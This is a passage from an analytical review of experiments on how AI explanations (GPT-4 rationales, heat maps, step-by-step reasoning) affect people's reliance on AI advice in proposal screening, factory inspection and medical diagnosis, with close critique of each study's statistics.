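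After reading the note, participants were willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation, although this calculation implies they should have been willing to pay more. The amount they would pay rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the two possible cases, the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports. Chan concludes that people fail to consider how their decision would depend on what the explanation said. Participants may have felt that the note had already explained the gap, without asking whether the gap was the reason for the label.

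The size of the drop is less certain than its cause, because everyone stated a price first without the note and then with it. Some people may have bid less the second time because they had lost interest. Loss of interest doesn't explain why those who got guidance bid more, since they answered in the same order. But the guidance may have made it obvious which answer the researcher considered correct.

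Chan's registration also planned to give some participants the explanation only after they had made their guess, when it could no longer help them. The amount they would pay for it then measures only their curiosity. Comparing that amount with what others would pay beforehand shows how much people value an explanation for helping them decide, which is the value that matters for overruling the algorithm.

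An employee with private information faces the same problem as these participants. An allocator who knows that a festival will take place near a shop should send more stock than the algorithm recommends if the algorithm uses only past sales. If it already includes local events, sending extra stock would count the festival twice, much as the investors counted competitiveness twice. A list of the algorithm's inputs may be enough for her to decide whether to adjust its recommendation, without a detailed account of its reasoning.

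A loan officer also has to know what her information means. Chan told all participants in a note that the training course was accredited and harmless, but a real loan officer would have to judge this herself. An experienced one might know which courses lead to jobs, and could use the explanation to correct the AI in the right cases. A beginner might accept any course as a good excuse. Chan's experiment couldn't show this difference because it gave participants the knowledge an expert would have had.

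## Screening innovation proposals with written AI rationales

In most of the experiments so far, an explanation described something about a model, such as its formula or how much each input contributed to a prediction. A language model can instead write out reasons for its recommendation. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how such rationales affect people who have to screen many proposals quickly. The rationales made people follow the AI more, but only when it recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective grounds.

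### Who screened the proposals and how

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social enterprises, runs yearly competitions and screens out about half of the entries before outside judges see them. The researchers, some of whom work at MIT Solve, randomly picked 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Between April and June 2024, 228 people decided which of these should advance to the next stage. Participants always made the final decision themselves, so this is another experiment on reliance.

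A proposal has to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's screeners regard three as objective: whether the project has at least a prototype, whether it addresses the challenge, and whether it depends on technology. They regard the other two as subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

The researchers counted 72 of the 228 participants as experts. Of these, 20 were MIT Solve staff and 52 were its reviewers and affiliates. The other participants were business undergraduates at the University of Washington (113) and students and recent graduates from a leadership programme for people from low-income families (43). Two articles about the study, Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) and Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, describe all the participants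 as experienced, but about two-thirds were not.

Each participant worked in two of three conditions, which the researchers assigned at random:

- no AI recommendation
- the AI's pass or fail recommendation on each criterion (the black-box condition)
- the same recommendations with a written rationale

Participants screened 5 to 15 proposals in each condition, with a timer counting down from two and a half minutes for each one. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

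The conditions differed less than you would expect from their names. Participants in the black-box condition could see which criterion a proposal had failed, so they had a partial explanation of the recommendation. Participants who received no recommendations could still open an AI-generated summary of each proposal.

### How a rationale differs from a SHAP plot

The recommendations came from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. For each criterion, the researchers gave it the proposal and two examples from the previous year, one that had passed and one that had failed. They asked it to reason step by step and then state the probability that the proposal met the criterion. They treated any probability below 75% as a fail, and on this basis the AI recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 proposals.

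A SHAP plot is calculated from the model's own predictions, but a written rationale has no such link to the model's workings. GPT-4 generates its reasons as it does any other text, from patterns in its training data, and Lane and colleagues stress that they are not a record of how it reached its decision. A rationale might criticise a clinic's business plan even though it was the applicant's clumsy English that lowered the score. The criticism could be sound, but a screener couldn't tell from it why the AI had rejected the proposal.

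Different reasoning might still have led to a different score, because a language model generates each word partly from the words before it, and here the reasoning came before the probability. But the text doesn't show which reasons affected the score or by how much.

It also leaves out the 75% threshold that affected the recommendation, because the prompt did not mention it. If GPT-4 gave a proposal a 70% chance of meeting a criterion, participants saw a fail, although the model had rated the proposal more likely than not to meet it.

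People also give reasons that don't describe how they reached a judgment. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told Communications of the ACM that someone who recognises a cat in a photograph may mention its pointy ears, but that this doesn't explain how she recognised it. According to the article, explanations produced separately from a decision could be chosen for plausibility rather than accuracy.

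Written text can also be based on a description of the model. MIT News reports that MIT researchers used language models to turn plots of this kind into plain language. Readers could then check the text against the plot. But good writing may not make the explanation more useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested well-written accounts of such explanations on five tasks. The accounts did not significantly improve accuracy on four tasks, and on the fifth they halved it, from 30% to 15%. Text with no useful content raised confidence too. The readers in those tests were language models standing in for people, so the results only suggest how people might respond.

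### When rationales changed decisions

Participants who saw no recommendations made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time. Agreement was 73% in the black-box condition and 75% with rationales. The 67% acceptance rate for AI recommendations reported in Okoone's article is an average across all conditions, including the one without recommendations.

Overall, then, the rationales added only two percentage points. Their effect was much larger for one kind of recommendation, as these agreement rates from the paper's regressions show:

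| The AI's recommendation | Proposals | No AI | Black box | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 11 | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 17 | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Rationales made no difference when the AI recommended passing a proposal. Agreement with objective rejections was slightly lower with rationales, though the drop could easily be due to chance. Rationales raised agreement with subjective rejections by about 12 points, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.006). But this result comes from only 17 proposals, and rationales for other proposals might have been less convincing.

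Without AI, participants passed 76% of those 17 proposals. An unexplained recommendation to reject reduced that share by about a quarter, and one with a rationale reduced it by about two-fifths. When the AI objected on objective grounds, the share they passed fell by roughly half with or without a rationale. The rationales therefore seem to have overcome some of people's resistance to the AI's opinions. The real estate experts in *Expl(AI)ned* also resisted explanations that contradicted their beliefs. However, Lane and colleagues did not measure what participants thought of each proposal before seeing the AI's view, so the experiment can't show how agreement between the two affected reliance.

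Okoone's article attributes the stronger effect on rejections to negativity bias, people's tendency to give more weight to negative information. One simpler explanation is that participants already followed 88% of unexplained recommendations to pass, which left little room for an increase. Another is that the prompt told GPT-4 to "let no solution not clearly meeting the criterion pass", which may have made its case for rejecting a proposal more forceful than its case for passing one.

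### Experts and students

The researchers counted people as experts if they were affiliated with MIT Solve as employees, reviewers or financial sponsors. This definition probably measures familiarity with the competition more than knowledge of health care. A sponsor with no medical background would count as an expert, but a student who had worked in a clinic would not.

Compared with having no AI, the recommendations raised agreement by these numbers of percentage points:

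| The AI's recommendation | Experts, black box | Experts, with rationale | Students, black box | Students, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 7 | 3 | 14 | 16 |
| Reject on objective criteria | 19 | 16 | 23 | 25 |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 12 | 27 | 23 | 34 |

In every comparison, the students moved further towards the AI's recommendation than the experts did. The difference was significant only for recommendations to pass that came with a rationale, which barely affected the experts. Without AI, the students' pass rate for these proposals was about 9 percentage points lower than the experts', so they also had more room to move towards the recommendation.

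Lane and colleagues conclude that the effects were consistent across experts and non-experts. The results for subjective rejections fit this conclusion, since adding a rationale raised agreement by about 14 points among experts and 11 among students. People who knew the competition were evidently still swayed. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points between the groups.

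### Persuasion, less effort or useful information

The rationales may have persuaded screeners without informing them, but they could also have helped them see real weaknesses. If the AI says without explanation that a project has no prototype, a screener knows what to look for in the application. She learns much less from a verdict that the proposal isn't worth a reviewer's time, so reasons would be more useful there. Useful information could therefore have its largest effect on subjective rejections, just as persuasion could.

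One way to tell them apart is to see whether rationales helped people choose better proposals. In a separate exercise, MIT Solve judges each rated six of the 48 proposals. The table shows how much higher the judges' average ratings were for proposals participants passed than for those they rejected, so a larger gap means better choices.

| What the judges rated | No AI | Black box | With rationale |
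|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Participants chose better with AI than without it. Lane and colleagues conclude that those in the black-box condition also did better than those given rationales, but the advantage is small, it is reversed for feasibility, and they report no test of it. A safer conclusion is that rationales changed people's decisions without visibly improving them, which counts against the idea that the rationales mainly provided useful information.

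It also fits what economists know about persuasion between people. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) reports an experiment in which explanations shifted people's beliefs, and those that best fitted the facts were the most persuasive. A language model can easily write a rationale that fits the details of a proposal. A later conference paper on the screening experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants agreed with the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across criteria. It suggests that people used coherence as a shortcut for judging whether the AI was right.

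Participants who saw rationales may also have checked the proposals less closely, even though time per proposal was about the same in all three conditions. The rationales were about 200 words long, so reading one at 240 words a minute takes 50 seconds, a third of the time on the timer. Anyone who read the rationale carefully without taking longer overall had less time for the proposal itself.

The researchers also recorded mouse clicks for everyone except the MIT Solve staff. They report that participants who clicked more were more likely to overrule objective rejections that came with a rationale, and take this as a sign of closer scrutiny. Their estimates don't support this. Without AI, one more unit of clicking (on a logarithmic scale) went with a change of −0.394 in the outcome, whether a participant passed the proposal. For participants with rationales, the figure is:

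−0.394 + 0.285 = −0.109

People who clicked more therefore still passed slightly fewer of these proposals, though the link was weaker than without AI. Clicks are also a poor measure of scrutiny, because someone may click to check the application or to read more of what the AI wrote.

According to Wright, the newest version of the paper makes the stronger claim that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person rightly rejects a mistaken recommendation, because people rely on the text instead of checking for themselves. This is plausible for people with two and a half minutes per proposal, but the time and click data in the earlier version are too weak to confirm it.

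A better test would have the language model write equally polished cases for passing and for rejecting each proposal, and show each participant one at random. If people mainly respond to useful information, the stronger case should move them more, but if they respond to good writing, they should move towards whichever case they read. A third group could get text of the same length that only repeats the recommendation, to show whether the reasons matter.

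According to Okoone's article, the researchers have proposed showing people both cases. Several of the screeners they interviewed wanted to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. This would help them notice when a rationale had changed their minds, but it would take more time.

### How much four experts can settle

Okoone's article reports that the researchers also compared participants' decisions with those of four human experts. Unexplained recommendations brought participants closer to the experts' view, but recommendations with rationales did not. Rationales led participants to pass fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected (false positives), but to reject substantially more that the experts would have passed (false negatives).

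The conference paper had reported that people screened better with either kind of AI than without AI. In both accounts, rationales did not improve decisions, but the accounts differ on whether AI with rationales is better than no AI.

A panel of four experts can easily be wrong or divided. Suppose each expert independently judges 70% of proposals correctly. The panel would then have a correct majority on about 65% of proposals, a tie on 26% and a wrong majority on 8%. For 48 proposals, that means about 31 correct verdicts, 13 ties and 4 mistakes. Experts may also change their minds. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) challenges the assumption that scientists' evaluations of early ideas are a fixed standard.

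Random mistakes by the panel would make it harder to see a difference between conditions, but would not usually create one. A preference shared by the experts is a more serious problem, particularly if they were more lenient than MIT Solve wanted its screeners to be. The researchers set the AI's threshold to match the organisers' aim of rejecting more than half of the proposals, but participants without AI rejected only 32%. If the experts were also lenient, anything that made participants follow the AI's rejections would increase false negatives. A stricter panel might have counted many of the same rejections as correct.

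Neither panel could tell which projects would have improved anyone's health, because that depends on what happens after funding. The comparison can show that rationales moved people away from expert opinion, but this is evidence of overreliance only if the experts were right about the proposals. Rejecting a good proposal is also harder for MIT Solve to correct than passing a weak one, because its judges can still turn down a weak proposal that gets through screening but never see the ones that screeners reject.

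## Explained advice in factory inspection and medical diagnosis

Questions in factory inspection and medical diagnosis usually have a right answer, unlike those at MIT Solve, where screeners could reasonably disagree about which proposals deserved to pass. Researchers can therefore measure separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. If explanations help people judge the AI, both rates should rise. If explanations only make the AI more convincing, people will follow more of both its correct and its wrong advice.

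All of these experiments concern reliance, not delegation.

### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In June and July 2021, workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. The 48 workers in the final sample had an average of 13.8 years of work experience. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, and together made 9,600 assessments.

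Every worker saw a reference image of a faultless board and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was. A randomly chosen group also got a heat map, a coloured overlay that highlights the parts of an image that matter most for the AI's output. Here it marked places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

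| Factory workers | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless boards that workers approved and the share of defective boards that they rejected. Someone who approved every board would judge 86% of them correctly but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

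Workers with heat maps did better on every measure, and both groups took about five seconds per board. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heat maps outperformed the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

The result on wrong predictions is statistically significant, but it is based on very few boards. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it misjudged only five of the 200, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. Heat maps led the average worker to overrule about 0.5 more of the AI's mistakes and follow about ten more of its correct predictions, so most of the improvement came from workers rejecting correct predictions less often.

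### Why a heat map is easy to check

A worker can check this kind of explanation by looking. If the map highlights one corner of the board, she can compare it with the same corner of the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. This works even when the AI has mistaken dust for a fault, because she can see the dust. An estate agent who reads that a park adds €30,000 to a flat's price can't check that figure by looking.

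Workers with heat maps overruled so many of the AI's five mistakes that they must have caught at least 92% of the defects it missed. Missed defects should be harder to catch than false alarms, because the map may highlight nothing on a board that the AI rates as faultless. Perhaps the map still highlighted these defects even though the score stayed above 90, or perhaps the workers found them without the map.

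People didn't need much expertise to benefit from the heat maps. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained online workers, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points among the factory workers. The researchers had expected experts to benefit because they could compare the explanation with what they knew about the product. The small gap suggests that knowing where to look was more important than product knowledge, at least when the screen also showed a picture of a faultless board.

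### Radiologists who overruled fewer mistakes

Heat maps had a different effect on radiologists. In February and March 2024, the same researchers asked 113 US radiologists, with an average of 13.5 years' experience, to decide whether chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, an abnormal area that may be cancer. Each radiologist assessed 50 X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion.

| Radiologists | Score only | Score and heat map |
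|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Radiologists with heat maps followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. The paper includes no significance test for the increase when the AI was wrong, and that increase is again based on only five images, so it may be due to chance. Still, these results don't suggest that heat maps helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

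The heat maps still improved accuracy because the AI was right about the other 45 images. On average, radiologists with heat maps got about four more of those right, and about 0.3 fewer of the five that the AI got wrong. The figures also imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion on about 10 of the 43 clear X-rays with heat maps, compared with 14 without. Radiologists tend to be cautious because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The heat maps seem to have made them less cautious without making them miss more lesions.

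Shadows on an X-ray are harder to judge than an empty space on a circuit board, and the radiologists had no picture of the same patient in good health to compare them with. When the map highlights a harmless shadow, a radiologist can see that something is there, which might make a false alarm more convincing.

### Written reasons for medical students

Written arguments are even harder to check. At MIT Solve, GPT-4's rationales had moved people towards its recommendations without visibly improving their choices. *AI Transparency Paradox*, a working paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, tested written explanations on cases with known right answers. In the experiment, 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese teaching hospital each read 15 real cases. They divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses for each case, once before and once after seeing advice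 from a version of GPT-4. The advice was right 73.4% of the time.

The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came with reasons, such as the patient's symptoms and test results, and whether it named one diagnosis with certainty or gave probabilities for several. Students earned more for putting a high probability on the correct diagnosis and lost most for being confidently wrong. Under the payment formula, their best strategy was to report their true beliefs.

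"Accuracy" in this experiment means the probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| With explanations | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Difference, in percentage points | +6.3 | −4.9 |

The paper reports these differences inconsistently, as +4.3 and −4.6 points in its abstract and +6.0 and −4.4 in its main text. In both versions, explanations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in most cases, explanations raised accuracy by about three points overall.

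When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' accuracy even if it gave probabilities instead of a single diagnosis. The drop was 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points with a single diagnosis, though the second figure isn't statistically significant and the difference between the two may be due to chance. Khanna and colleagues suggest that students treated a spread of probabilities as weak evidence when it came without reasons, but that a coherent explanation made them forget the uncertainty.

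Students who had been right to begin with lost the most. This table shows accuracy after the advice, according to whether a student's first diagnosis was correct:

| First diagnosis | AI | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Correct | wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations moved students about 14 points towards the correct diagnosis when the AI contradicted a wrong answer, and about as far away from it when the AI contradicted a correct one. The students' own knowledge did little to limit the harm. Before seeing any advice, the students in the second row gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 79.9%, and even advice without an explanation cut this by more than half.

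The paper's introduction attributes these effects to uncertain students, but the figures come from grouping students by whether they were right, not by how sure they were. Some students who were right and confident may still have changed their minds.

The AI's reasons may have been hard to resist because they were partly true. If it recommends a diagnosis because the patient has abdominal pain and a high white blood cell count, a student can confirm both facts in the case. But she needs medical knowledge to judge whether they point to that diagnosis rather than another.

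### How much weight the students gave the AI

The researchers also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' changes of mind. Suppose a student gives a diagnosis the probability p, and the AI, which is right with probability μ, then recommends it. If the AI's mistakes fall equally on the other four diagnoses, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4]

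With p at 40% and μ at 73%, the student should raise her estimate to about 88%. If she raises it to 95%, she is treating the AI as if it were right about 88% of the time.

By this measure, when the AI was right, students acted as if its accuracy were 83.9% without explanations and 88.2% with them. When it was wrong, the figures were 75.8% and 79.2%. So students relied too heavily on the AI even without explanations, and explanations increased their reliance by three or four percentage points whether the advice was right or wrong.

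The measure probably overstates the problem in cases where the AI was right. A student who recognises the AI's reasons as medically sound has learned something about that case, and should trust the advice more than the AI's average record would justify. But students should also have trusted the advice less when the reasons were bad, and they did not.

### How the AI's accuracy changes the result

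Agreeing with an AI more often can be good or bad, depending on how often the AI is right. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions with an AI's help. Without explanations, she follows 80% of its correct advice and 50% of its wrong advice. Explanations raise both figures by ten percentage points, so they don't help her tell good advice from bad.

| How often the AI is right | Her accuracy without explanations | Her accuracy with explanations | Change, in percentage points |
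|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 85% | +8 |
| 70% | 71% | 75% | +4 |
| 50% | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| 30% | 59% | 55% | −4 |

In the first row, for example, she gets 77% of her answers right without explanations (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%) and 85% with them (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40%).

The break-even point is 50% in this example only because explanations affect right and wrong advice equally. For the medical students, who gained 6.3 points from explanations of right advice and lost 4.9 from explanations of wrong advice, it would be about 44%. The break-even point also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm, explanations can raise the number of correct diagnoses and still leave patients worse off.

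The choice of cases can therefore determine an experiment's result. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with the AI will look like an improvement.

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. This would work if the AI were usually confident when right and unsure when wrong. If it were confident when wrong, doctors would get explanations for the mistakes they most needed to question.

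The average can also hide a group of patients for whom the AI is usually wrong. If a model is right for 90% of all patients but only 30% of those over 80, explanations like those in the table would improve diagnosis overall but make it worse for the oldest patients, unless doctors noticed that the model fails for that group.

### Heat maps of deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations make such failures visible. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. They used each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

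Clinicians judged two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model predicted a high chance of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers had trained it to predict age from the X-ray and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

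| | Accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model, heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 |

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased models reduced this to 61.7%, and adding heat maps raised it by only 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heat maps could have lowered accuracy slightly or reversed more than half of the decline.

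The heat maps did show what was wrong with the models. The maps for the model that reacted to age highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs. Another model associated being overweight with heart failure, and its heat map highlighted body fat, one of the researchers told Axios (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023).

But clinicians had to infer from a map highlighting the collarbones that the model was guessing the patient's age. Someone who didn't know that models can take such shortcuts might assume that the AI had found a sign of disease that doctors overlook. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. The researchers suggested that more training, or explanations in words, might help.

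Even a clinician who recognised the bias would only have learned to ignore the AI and rely on her own judgment, which was right 73% of the time. A factory worker who sees that the highlighted component is in place learns both that the AI is wrong and what the right answer is.

Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, apparently this one, in which explanations of an ordinary model raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. They suggest that participants trusted the AI less because they were also shown biased explanations. That could explain the small gain, but it doesn't fit well with how readily clinicians accepted the biased predictions.

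The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This experiment suggests that clinicians can't reliably find a hidden bias this way, at least from heat maps and without training. An auditor with access to thousands of cases would be better placed to find it.

### Marked X-rays and typical examples

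Heat maps and marked regions are local explanations. In an experiment from April to September 2022, another group of researchers compared marked regions with a more general kind of explanation. The participants were 220 US physicians: 132 radiologists, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training, and the median time in practice was three years.

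Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that was presented as coming from an AI but was written by human experts. The advice was wrong in two cases. One group saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supported the suggested diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The researchers called this a global explanation because it described the AI's general method, though it did not show how much weight each feature had.

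Accuracy was as follows:

| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes led to significantly better diagnoses when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the difference was small and could be due to chance, though the researchers warn that they had too few such cases to detect a moderate effect. Physicians also spent less time on the advice when it came with boxes, about 19 seconds rather than 23.

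The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure they called "simple trust", which is high when someone quickly adopts the AI's diagnosis. Boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. A box can make checking faster, as it did at Siemens, so quick agreement isn't always careless. But a physician who had checked the marked area should have agreed more slowly, or not at all, when the advice was wrong.

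In this experiment, boxes were more useful than typical examples when the advice was right. Because everyone got an explanation, the experiment doesn't show whether either kind was better than advice alone.

Expertise affected which explanations helped. The AI's advice came with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists more than typical examples did only at low confidence, and helped the other doctors more only at high confidence. The researchers suggest that high-confidence advice with boxes particularly swayed the non-experts, while experts were sceptical of low-confidence advice with a typical example. Radiologists also saw a bigger difference in usefulness between right and wrong advice than the other doctors did, which suggests they were better at telling the two apart.

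### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which radiologists received written advice from GPT-4. The 101 participants worked in the United States and had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from descriptions and scans, writing out their answers instead of choosing from a list.

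A control group worked without AI. The others got one of three kinds of advice: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with no AI, accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points with the short answer, 2.5 with the list, and 12.2 with step-by-step reasoning. Only the last gain was statistically significant. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the short answer.

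Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors. The rates at which radiologists followed the AI's diagnosis, or the first one on its list, give only partial support for this:

| Type of advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

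The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists accepted far fewer mistakes with step-by-step reasoning than with the list. Step-by-step reasoning made no clear difference to how often they accepted mistakes compared with the short answer, and its advantage over the short answer came from cases where the advice was correct.

Some of that advantage came from GPT-4 being more accurate when asked to reason step by step. It was right in about 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave a short answer. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But they found no significant benefit from it in cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong.

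Radiologists accepted a surprising number of mistakes from a list of alternatives, since a list would seem to encourage comparison. The researchers suggest that five named options look complete, so people stop thinking of others. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and those in the lists may have been more plausible. In the paper's example, a patient had an eye melanoma that had spread, and the list put "metastatic carcinoma" first, which is wrong but close enough to seem plausible.

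The radiologists may have judged the diagnosis itself, without relying much on the reasoning. When the step-by-step diagnosis was right but its explanation contained errors, they followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was also correct. This may be why they resisted wrong advice better than the Chinese students, who were less able to reach a diagnosis on their own. However, the two experiments used different cases and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

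### Expertise, visible errors and the form of the explanation

The effects of explanations on right and wrong advice varied a great deal between the experiments:

| Who decided | Explanation | What they could check by looking | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | heat map | whether the board had a defect | followed it more | overruled it more |
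| Radiologists, chest X-rays | heat map | whether something was there, but not always what | followed it more | overruled it less, perhaps by chance |
| Hospital clinicians | heat map | whether the AI used the relevant area | accuracy slightly higher | no clear effect |
| Medical students | written reasons | whether the stated symptoms were in the case | more accurate | less accurate |
| Radiologists with GPT-4 | step-by-step reasoning | whether the stated findings were in the case | followed it slightly more | no clear effect |

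The comparison group in the last row got the short answer. For the hospital clinicians, the last two columns refer to the standard and the biased models.

How visible the error is seems to matter more than the user's job title. Only the factory workers clearly overruled more mistakes with explanations, and theirs was the only task where the explanation pointed to something that showed whether the AI was right. Untrained people benefited almost as much. Explanations did not help the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment catch more of the AI's mistakes, although expertise should matter more when the highlighted area needs interpretation.

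The researchers mostly measured expertise by profession, specialty or years of work, none of which shows whether a person knows the answer in a particular case. Khanna and colleagues came closest to measuring that by recording each student's first diagnosis. They found that knowing the answer did not protect students from a well-explained mistake. None of the experiments gave the same explained advice to students and senior specialists, so it is unclear how much more resistant the specialists would have been.

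Specialised knowledge made little difference to how GPT-4's reasoning affected radiologists. Compared with working without AI, the reasoning raised specialists' accuracy by 13 points on cases in their own field, close to the 12.2-point gain for the whole sample.

The form of an explanation determines which errors a user can find. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) is an observation study of radiologists who used AI to determine how far a cancer had spread. One form of explanation let them check individual lesions but not how the AI had derived a stage from them. If the AI marked every tumour correctly but assigned the wrong stage, a radiologist who checked only the marks would approve the wrong stage. Radiologists put the most trust in the explanation that resembled clinical reasoning, but it was also more demanding to read.

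### Evidence beyond single experiments

Medical research also finds that the benefits of explanations are uneven. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) counted 13 studies of how explainable AI affects clinicians' performance. Compared with unexplained AI, it improved performance in five studies, had no effect in six and worsened performance in two. This count gives every study equal weight, although the share of wrong advice in each could determine whether explanations helped.

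An explanation may add little when the AI's prediction is already useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced those predictions. The second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

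*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found that clinicians were more prone to overreliance on AI when they were short of time or when its explanations were highly reassuring.

None of the experiments in the table above tested explanations on cases of patients awaiting treatment. Even the Siemens experiment, run in the factory with its own staff, used a prepared set of images. Spitzer and colleagues leave tests in routine care to future research.

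Such tests could give different results because disease is rarer in practice. In the chest X-ray experiment, 14% of the images showed a lesion, more than radiologists would normally see. Senoner and colleagues expect this to have made little difference, since both groups saw the same images. But the share of images with lesions affects how often the AI's warnings are right. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it flagged eight of the 50 X-rays, five of them correctly. If only 20 of 1,000 patients had a lesion, the same AI would flag about 14 of them along with 68 healthy people, so only about one warning in six would be right.

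The AI would still be right about 93% of all patients, because it would correctly clear most of the healthy ones. A heat map would prevent unnecessary scans if it made radiologists accept more of these clearances, but would lead to more of them if it made radiologists accept more warnings. Radiologists could agree with the AI equally often either way, so a hospital trial would have to report accepted clearances and accepted warnings separately.

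## Experts and novices working with language models

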